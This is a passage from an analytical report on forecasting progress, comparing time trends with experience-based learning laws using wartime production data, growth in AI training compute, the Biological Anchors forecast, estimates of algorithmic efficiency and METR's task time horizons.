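- an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives
- monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department, seven of which went into the main estimate

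They then estimated how cost responded to time and experience together:

$$\Delta \log y_t = -a - b\,\Delta \log x_t + \text{noise}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change since the previous month. For the 523 products with only two costs each, they relied on differences between products, since experience had grown much more for some than for others. Time and experience were still correlated, at 0.59 to 0.86 in the three datasets, but less than in most earlier studies.

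| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth in experience | Exponent, $b$ | Share due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.217 | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.055 | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.106 | 46% | 54% |

The rates are in natural logarithms. For labour hours, experience accounts for 4.4 (0.217 × 20.1) of the 6.6 points, or two thirds. The published version (2022) describes the two causes as having "roughly similar proportions". Monthly output made almost no difference once the equation included time and experience, which is further evidence against Goddard's law.

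A forecaster who left out the time trend would have overestimated the effect of experience. In the unit-cost data, the learning rate is 6.6% per doubling of experience without the trend and 3.7% with it.

The shares depend on how fast experience was growing, so they don't apply directly to other periods. If experience had grown by 10% a year instead of 3.5% a month, its share in the contract-price estimates would be less than a fifth, even with the same exponent.

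### How far to trust the wartime result

The evidence for an effect of experience is strongest in the data on labour hours, where the estimated effect barely changed when the researchers gave each product its own time trend. In the data on contract prices, the same change made the estimated effect disappear, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate. The government also often used Wright's law when negotiating these prices with aircraft makers, so the prices may have followed the law partly because the negotiators believed in it.

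For the labour data, the researchers made no allowance for units built before the records began, which makes early growth in experience look faster than it was. Under other assumptions about earlier production, time often accounted for more of the decline across the three datasets, up to about 70%. But the time trend in labour hours is about 23% a year, which is much too fast to be ordinary progress elsewhere in the economy. Some of it probably came from new machinery, and if wartime orders paid for that machinery, higher demand caused part of the decline attributed to time.

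Research also grew very fast during the war, and the researchers had no monthly figures for it by product. If research lowered costs, both shares include some of its effect. They doubt that this accounts for the result, because the goal of military research was often better weapons rather than cheaper ones.

Even with these problems, the wartime study is much better evidence of causation than any hindcast, and it strongly suggests that experience had some effect. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a modern product, because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, the conditions in which Magee and colleagues expected experience curves to work best. Even then the effect wasn't universal. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped rising once the company cut production, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the earlier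 gains.

American manufacturing as a whole became less productive even as weapons got cheaper. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. Both can happen at once because a factory that switches from cars to tanks gives up a product it makes well for one it has never made. It can get steadily better at making tanks while remaining less productive than before. Extra demand for one product can therefore lower its cost without speeding up progress in general.

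### If investment jumps or collapses

Suppose a product costs 100 dollars in year 0. The natural logarithm of its cost has been falling by 0.10 a year, and the natural logarithm of experience has been rising by 0.20 a year. If both trends continue, the product will cost 37 dollars in year 10, whatever caused the decline. The table shows what happens if a surge of investment raises experience in year 10 to four times its expected level, or a slump reduces it to a quarter of that level.

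| Cause of the past decline | Surge (dollars) | No change (dollars) | Slump (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Time and experience equally | 26 | 37 | 52 |
| Experience only | 18 | 37 | 74 |

If experience caused all of the past fall in cost, the surge halves the cost in year 10. If experience caused half of the fall, which is roughly what the wartime study found, the surge lowers the cost by 29%. If the fall came entirely from the passage of time, the surge doesn't lower the cost at all, and a government that only wanted a cheap product would do better to wait. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite the wartime study but still consider it an open question how best to forecast solar costs once solar's growth slows.

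Averages over hundreds of products are a poor guide to any one of them. The army's Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, paid higher prices as experience grew. Lafond and colleagues therefore advise governments to check that a product has become cheaper with experience before subsidising it. Clancy would not rely on learning by doing where progress requires a completely different manufacturing method.

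If research is the hidden cause of falling costs, the effect of a surge in production depends on the sales companies expect. At the chemical company that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied, expected sales justified the research that cut costs. A lasting subsidy could also lead companies to fund research, while a single large order might not. A government could also lower costs by funding the research directly, without buying any extra units.

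The table assumes that the time trend continues through the slump. This is reasonable if orders fall sharply for one product while research continues elsewhere. It is much less safe if investment falls across a whole field, as it could in AI, because the same cut might end the research behind the trend. With the even split and no further progress from the time trend, the product would still cost 86 dollars in year 10, more than in any row of the table.

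## Extrapolating computing hardware and training compute

Training compute has grown faster than any technology in the historical tests has improved. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. DNA sequencing, the fastest improver among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, got cheaper by a factor of only 2.3 a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the growth in training compute comes from companies spending more money rather than from better technology.

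### The parts of training compute

Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 article about the limits of chips, writes the compute of a training run as a product:

$$C = T \times N \times F \times u$$

Here $T$ is the length of the run, $N$ is the number of chips, $F$ is the top speed of each chip and $u$ is utilization, the share of time the chips spend calculating instead of waiting for data. Utilization was 30–75% in 2023. It can't exceed 100%, so it can't drive growth for long. Doubling it from 40% to 80% would equal about five months of growth at the current rate.

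The number and speed of the chips depend on how much money a company has and how much computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for the rest.

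Some of the extra spending pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If the cost of a run is proportional to its length, the value of the chips in use has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. Longer runs then account for about a fifth of the growth in compute. Epoch AI's figure is about a third, but it covers the period since 2018.

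Performance per dollar is a technology trend like those in the hindcasts. The length of a training run and the number of chips it uses are business decisions, and the laws of progress don't apply to them.

### Chips against time, output and investment

A growth factor of 1.49 a year means the cost of a calculation falls by 33% a year. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, 1.35, implies a fall of 26%. The costs of transistors and memory chips fell somewhat faster in the historical data, by 39% and 36% a year, so the rate for AI chips is well within the range that researchers have tested.

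However, the recent figure is a poor estimate of the drift, because it is based on very little data and mostly reflects one jump. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Forecasts also depend on which measure is extrapolated. Constantin reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, although manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. Anyone extrapolating that cost in 2010 would have missed the break in the trend. But the cost per calculation on AI chips, which is what matters for training a model, has still fallen since then.

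Published tests don't show whether time or cumulative output predicts chip progress better, because both fit the history of transistors and memory chips equally well. The same problem arises with AI chips. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If we use that total as a proxy for cumulative output, Sahal's identity gives an exponent of 0.33, or a learning rate of 21% per doubling. If growth in total capacity then slowed to a factor of 2 a year, Wright's law would forecast that performance per dollar grows by 26% a year, while Moore's law would still forecast 49%. After five years the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 2.3.

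Some slowdown is likely. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023, so growth in total capacity should also fall towards 2.5. But 21% is not a reliable learning rate. Emberson's total counts computing power, not chips, so a faster chip raises both measured experience and performance per dollar, even if manufacturers learned nothing from making chips.

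Cumulative investment is a third candidate. In an online discussion of AI forecasts in December 2025, one participant compared how well money and time fitted chip progress up to 2010. The industry's annual revenue and investment fitted rather badly. Cumulative investment fitted much better, and calendar years fitted slightly better still. Lagging investment by three years made no important difference.

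This is very weak evidence for Moore's law. It comes from an AI-generated plot of one industry, and it measures fit with the past instead of forecast error. Cumulative investment rose steadily over time, so a slight difference in fit between investment and time could come from almost anything. The participant also expected cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, but only because companies invested less once chip progress had slowed. That would be Nordhaus's problem again, with progress driving investment, its supposed cause.

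Another participant noticed that each doubling of cumulative investment seemed to bring more progress in later years than in earlier ones. Under a Wright-type law, each doubling should bring the same amount. If the pattern is real, time may be a proxy for factors that the investment figures don't include, such as research elsewhere or better computers for designing chips.

### How long spending can keep growing

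Companies can change their spending much faster than engineers can change a technology. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year.

If it quadrupled every year, Anthropic's annual rate of about $40 billion would pass $1 trillion around the end of 2028. The world now invests roughly $1 trillion in AI infrastructure each year. Epoch AI argues that investment on this scale couldn't speed up further without dramatic economic changes.

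The leading AI companies' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while, because they probably use less than half of all AI compute. Suppose they use a third, and their compute grows fivefold each year while the world's grows by a factor of 3.3. They would be using all of it after 2.6 years. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as manufacturers expanded the world's supply.

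The length of training runs has a limit too. A developer with a fixed release date can start training $L$ years earlier, but then has to use chips and algorithms that are $L$ years older. If chips and algorithms together improve at rate $g$, the useful compute from the run is proportional to

$$L e^{-gL}$$

which is largest when $L = 1/g$. With chips improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, $g$ is 1.4 in natural logarithms, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6. Companies could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

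Construction may make that difficult. The largest AI data centers now use close to a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the capacity of the largest site will have grown by a factor of only about 2.2 a year. To keep up the current growth in training compute, companies would have to devote more of a site to a single run or spread runs across several sites. Epoch AI still expects the current trends to continue through 2030.

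Forecasts based on limits can also fail badly. In one of Constantin's scenarios, training compute could grow at most threefold between 2023 and 2030 because of the time chips spend moving data to and from memory. Actual training compute had grown at least tenfold by mid-2025. Constantin had named several ways around the limit, including stacked memory and algorithms that use memory less often. A limit calculated from today's methods is therefore a weak reason to expect a trend to stop, unless there is also reason to think engineers can't get around it.

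### Two old extrapolations of training compute

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, by Amodei and Hernandez, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run so far trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

Extending OpenAI's trend would have produced forecasts that were far too high. Even from a later starting point, GPT-3's roughly $10^{23}$ operations in mid-2020, a doubling time of 3.4 months gives $2 \times 10^{28}$ by mid-2025, about 40 times the figure for Grok 4. With performance per dollar improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, spending on a single training run would have had to grow about 46,000-fold over those five years. Carey had already pointed out in 2018 that spending can't outgrow the economy by such a margin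 for many years.

Epoch AI accounted for that objection in a set of projections in 2022. It started from a doubling time of six months and assumed that growth would eventually return to its older rate, a doubling every 20 months or so. It gave a 75% weight to fast growth lasting about 8 more years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18. Across 10,000 simulated paths, the median for the largest training run of 2025 was $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, with a range from 2 to $14 \times 10^{25}$.

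This time the forecast was too low. Grok 4 used about six times as much training compute as the median projection and 3.6 times the top of the range. Six times is 14 months of growth at the current rate, so the projection was much closer than an extension of OpenAI's trend, but its range was too narrow. The simulated paths differed in their growth rates and in when they slowed down, but all were smooth, without the yearly shocks that make forecast errors accumulate in a random walk. The researchers did describe their results as projections of past trends, not predictions.

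The actual outcomes are uncertain because AI companies seldom disclose training compute. Bachler (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. An error that large in the figure for Grok 4 could account for the whole gap between the 2022 projection and the estimate, or mean that the true gap is much larger. The 3.4-month doubling time would match the outcome only if the error were even larger.

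Since Grok 4, the trend has been harder to see. Fivefold annual growth would put the largest run at about $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations by December 2026, ten times the size of Grok 4's, and no run of that size is publicly known. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than $10^{26}$ operations, often considerably less. A commenter adds that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so a few could have used more. The first model above $10^{26}$ in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025, so some of the best models of 2026 used less compute than a model from early 2025.

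A shortage of chips doesn't explain this. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that one site could by then repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. Companies instead put a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals. A company that can get a better model by using its compute for experiments has little reason to keep the training trend going, however long it has lasted.

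### Biological Anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined several such extrapolations into a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Biological Anchors, her report, first estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI, using quantities from biology as anchors. One was the computing capacity of the human brain, and another was the total computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra then took a weighted average of the anchors.

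The rest of the forecast was about when a developer could afford that much. Cotra extrapolated how much companies would spend, how much compute a dollar would buy and how much better algorithms would stretch that compute. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, which counts a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency as equal to twice as many operations. In a simplified version with constant growth, the wait in years is

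$$\frac{\log R - \log C_0}{\log g_c + \log g_a}$$

where $R$ is the compute required, $C_0$ is the compute of the largest run today, and $g_c$ and $g_a$ are the yearly growth factors of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

The report put the median date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, draws on a report card by John Crox that compares the assumed rates with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but in the data it grew by a factor of 10.7. Spending and the price of compute were both close to the forecast. The forecast for growth in compute was somewhat too low because Cotra had left out the growing length of training runs. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. Cotra had acknowledged that this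 was the least researched part of the model.

The retrospective gives only the errors' combined effect on the date. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. Crox got 2030 using Epoch AI's rates. The simplified formula roughly shows how much each error contributed. The table starts from GPT-3's $10^{23}$ operations in 2020 and uses a requirement of $10^{34.4}$, the median anchor in Epoch AI's 2022 analysis.

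| Rates used | Growth in compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed in 2020 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2040 |
| Compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2037 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2032 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2031 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone moves the date by eight years, and correcting compute alone moves it by about three and a half. (The first row is earlier than Cotra's own median because the formula never lets spending growth slow down, as the full model did.)

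A mistake about how fast compute grows matters more here than a moderate mistake about how much compute AGI needs. If AGI needs ten times as much compute as expected, the forecast date moves 1.8 years later at the growth rates assumed in 2020, and only one year later at the corrected rates. However, the anchors differ from each other by far more than a factor of ten. In Epoch AI's 2022 projections, which left out algorithmic progress, training compute passed the lowest anchor in 2030, the median one in 2046 and the highest in 2072. Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of anchor did not matter much, because the most plausible one was near the average, but concedes that this may have been luck.

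The retrospective treats the corrected date of 2030 as a success for the method because it matches what many forecasters now believe. This match shows only that the forecasts agree, whereas a hindcast compares a forecast with what actually happened. So far, only the inputs to Biological Anchors can be tested this way.

The original forecast is easier to fault for being too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised the model for treating the rates of progress in chip prices and algorithms as fixed, when both were uncertain and could change over time. The blogger nostalgebraist had also warned that the elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

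## Extrapolating algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency, the input that Biological Anchors got most wrong, is hard to measure because researchers can only infer it by comparing models of different ages.

### Holding performance fixed

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track how the least compute needed to reach it falls over the years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers, using the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet named the right object within five guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image test. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match that accuracy.

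EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. That is about five and a half doublings in seven years, or one roughly every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months.

Small choices change the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls how fast a network learns often raised the measured efficiency of later networks by a factor of two to four. The choice of task matters even more. For machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, which means efficiency doubled every six months.

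This method also misses whatever progress made the chosen level possible, because the record starts only when a model first reaches that level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argue that AlexNet's level is low enough to make progress look slow. They fit an equation instead and estimate a doubling time of nine months for image classifiers.

### Adding time to a scaling equation

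The fitted-equation method uses models at every level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a known relationship between a language model's size, its training data and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They then added time:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}e^{-\alpha_y t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}e^{-\beta_y t}$$

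Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), $D$ is the amount of training text and $t$ is time in years. The other letters are constants. Because of the two exponentials, the same number of parameters and amount of text give a lower loss each year.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.04. Doubling the text then multiplies the second term by $2^{-0.04}$, or 0.973, which cuts it by 2.7%. If progress also cuts that term by 2.7% a year, a year of progress has the same effect as doubling the text. Suppose progress also doubles the value of each parameter every 28 months. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so the two rates add to $1/12 + 1/28 = 1/8.4$ doublings a month, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months.

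The split between text and parameters is invented, but 8.4 months is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They based it on 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, and across the ten best, the median was 7.8 months and the interval was 1.5 to 17.6 months.

They compared the versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from all the others. The preferred version did well ($R^2$ of about 0.91). This test isn't a hindcast, because it can use models from 2019 to predict one from 2018. Versions that allowed for different or changing exponents did nearly as well, so the data give little evidence on whether the gain is the same at every scale.

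They also extrapolated that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to using about 22,000 times as much compute, although every gain they observed in their data was smaller than 10,000-fold.

Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the result is very sensitive to $\beta$. Ho and colleagues estimated it at around 0.04, but experiments that vary the data and keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. With that exponent, the same 2.7% yearly cut is equivalent to only 8% more text a year, rather than 100% more. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests the published rate could be nine times too high.

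The low exponent may be due to companies deciding how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If a company with better algorithms trains on less text, a fit to the resulting models will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the effect of time. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when companies with better algorithms used less data, and at 16.5% when they used more. Ho and colleagues instead attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

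### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, partly avoided this problem. They combined 38 tests into one capability score, $C$, and related it to training compute, $F$:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

They estimated $k$ within families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that algorithmic progress couldn't distort it. The average was 0.168. For leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Gaining 0.297 points from compute alone would take $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. But the central estimate was fourfold with one Llama family's $k$ and twentyfold with another's.

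Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the recent estimates, including Scher's of 20 times a year, and gives a best guess of 10 times a year. Patel and Han (2026) give the lowest recent figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
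| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's is an 80% range for a personal guess that includes later stages of training. Epoch AI also reports that updated data widened the 2024 range to between 1.5 and 64.

Some of the spread is noise. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, the gain over a year would be a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million.

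Patel and Han's range is narrow because they ran an experiment instead of fitting an equation to other people's models. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two factors.

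Patel and Han's range covers only the noise in their experiment. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, and they say that many innovations may help only in larger ones. They also left out text written by other models, which developers now use widely. Their figure is a credible measure of progress in small training runs but is probably too low for large ones.

Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold gain per year may be too high. At that rate, training would have become nearly a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' algorithms are not very different.

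### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress implies that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small language models of old and new designs.

Researchers started with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Each modern component reduced compute by less than a factor of two. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before transformers arrived in 2017, and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at this scale. Multiplying the separately measured savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so this method overstates the innovations'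 combined effect.

Next they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model has some loss, and they subtracted an estimate of this minimum. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as models improve. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A transformer with 2017-style components had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so the later components helped about equally at every size.

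Rising compute can look like algorithmic progress over time. Suppose researchers invent one new design, and its advantage over the old one doubles whenever training compute quadruples. In year 0, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10. If companies quadruple their training compute every year, that factor grows to 20 in year 1, 40 in year 2 and 80 in year 3. Anyone who compares each year's models with the old design will report that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, although nobody has invented anything since year 0. The measured progress will stop if companies stop increasing their compute.

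Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents that imply the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as the 0.39 power of the transformer's compute ($0.093/0.067 - 1$). Training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which would raise the advantage by about 73% a year. Their estimate, based on historical model sizes, is 63%. The same series of models shows no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM.

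They then extrapolated the efficiency gains to 2023 training budgets, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The total gain since the LSTM came to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The move to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more text accounted for another factor of 3.7. Both changes matter more with more compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ operations, the whole gain might be only 20-fold.

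The total is very uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ operations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. If the curves stay fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, the total falls to 485 when the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller than measured and rises to 35,860 when it is 25% larger. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

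The study may even understate how much of the efficiency gain depends on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at $10^{22}$ operations in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ in the other.

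But scale can't explain all of the progress. Epoch AI points out that AI capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, and considers better data a likelier reason. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data in their experiments, and they left out the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Past measurements therefore probably mix at least three things: new algorithms, better data and the growing benefit from a few old inventions.

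The mixture matters most to a forecaster if growth in training compute slows. Suppose it drops from 4.1-fold to twofold a year. A forecaster who extrapolates efficiency over time would still expect it to grow 73% a year, while one who ties it entirely to scale would expect 31% ($2^{0.39} = 1.31$). After five years, their forecasts of efficiency would differ by a factor of four. Models like Biological Anchors, which multiply a compute trend by a separate efficiency trend, would miss the slowdown's effect on efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them.

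### What would count as experience

A Wright-type law for algorithms would relate efficiency to experience, measured as the total amount of research so far. Training scale doesn't measure experience in this sense, because it describes the size of one run and doesn't accumulate. Epoch AI describes a standard measure of the relationship, the returns to research $r$, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. Published estimates of $r$ range from below 1 to above 1 and are very uncertain, partly because "research effort" can be defined in several ways.

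Researcher effort would be the closest match to factory labour, but the available figures are crude. Hernandez and Brown cite investment in AI companies, which rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018. That figure includes mergers and share offerings, and much of the money paid for things other than research on algorithms.

**Experiments run** would be the closest equivalent to Wright's count of airplanes, since each experiment is a chance to learn something. None of the studies above counts them. The roughly 200 papers behind the 2024 estimate reflect some of the published experiments, but companies rarely publish their failed ones.

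**Compute spent on research** has the best data. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research and development compute for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's figures. The series covers a single company, combines experiments with final training runs and depends on guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid. In their model of time horizons, they assume that efficiency, $Q$, responds to experimental compute, $E$, as follows:

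$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^{1-\phi}E^{\lambda}$$

The larger $\phi$ is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. Rearranging the equation shows that $Q^{\phi}$ rises in proportion to the running total of $E^{\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 1, efficiency in the long run grows as a power of cumulative research compute, which is Wright's law with $r = 1/\phi$.

However, OpenAI's compute grew at a roughly constant rate over those years, so by Sahal's identity a time trend would fit equally well. Researchers may also credit research effort with gains that come from old inventions working better at larger scale. This is because they usually define algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in training compute doesn't explain, and then relate it to research effort.

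No published study appears to have used any of these measures to forecast algorithmic efficiency out of sample and compared the errors with those of a time trend. Patel and Han's yearly recipes and text collections would be a good starting point for such a study. Researchers could train models with each year's recipe and text collection at several scales, fit competing rules to the results for 2019 to 2023, and forecast efficiency for 2024 and 2025. The rules would predict efficiency from the date, cumulative researcher effort, cumulative research compute or the scale of training.

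The test should score each rule at a fixed amount of compute and at the amount that leading developers used that year. This would distinguish a pure time trend, which predicts the same gain at both, from a pure scale rule, which predicts no gain at the fixed amount. The test should also score the research-based rules both with actual inputs and with inputs forecast from past data. Using forecast inputs removes the advantage that Wright's law had in earlier hindcasts.

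With only seven yearly combinations, the test yields just three forecast errors per rule at each scale if the first fit needs five of them. Other tasks, such as image recognition and translation, would add series, but these would help distinguish the rules only if research on the tasks had grown at different rates. The period since Grok 4 could be especially useful because research has continued without a larger known training run.

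## Extrapolating AI capability

Forecasters extrapolate training compute and algorithmic efficiency mainly to predict how capable future AI models will be. They can also extrapolate capability directly, usually with METR's time horizon.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled people as they attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of the task, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable human times, it often uses an expert's estimate. An AI model then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

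As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers then fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. If $\alpha$ is 4.2 and $\beta$ is 0.6, the horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. At an 80% success rate the left side is 1.39, which gives a horizon of 26 minutes, about a fifth as long.

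A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

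METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' time horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. It doesn't use release dates to estimate the time horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

### From seven months to 3.6

In METR's original trend, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Progress then seemed to speed up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

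METR changed its task set twice. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human completion times for only five of those 31. By May 2026, it was warning that measured time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with this set. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

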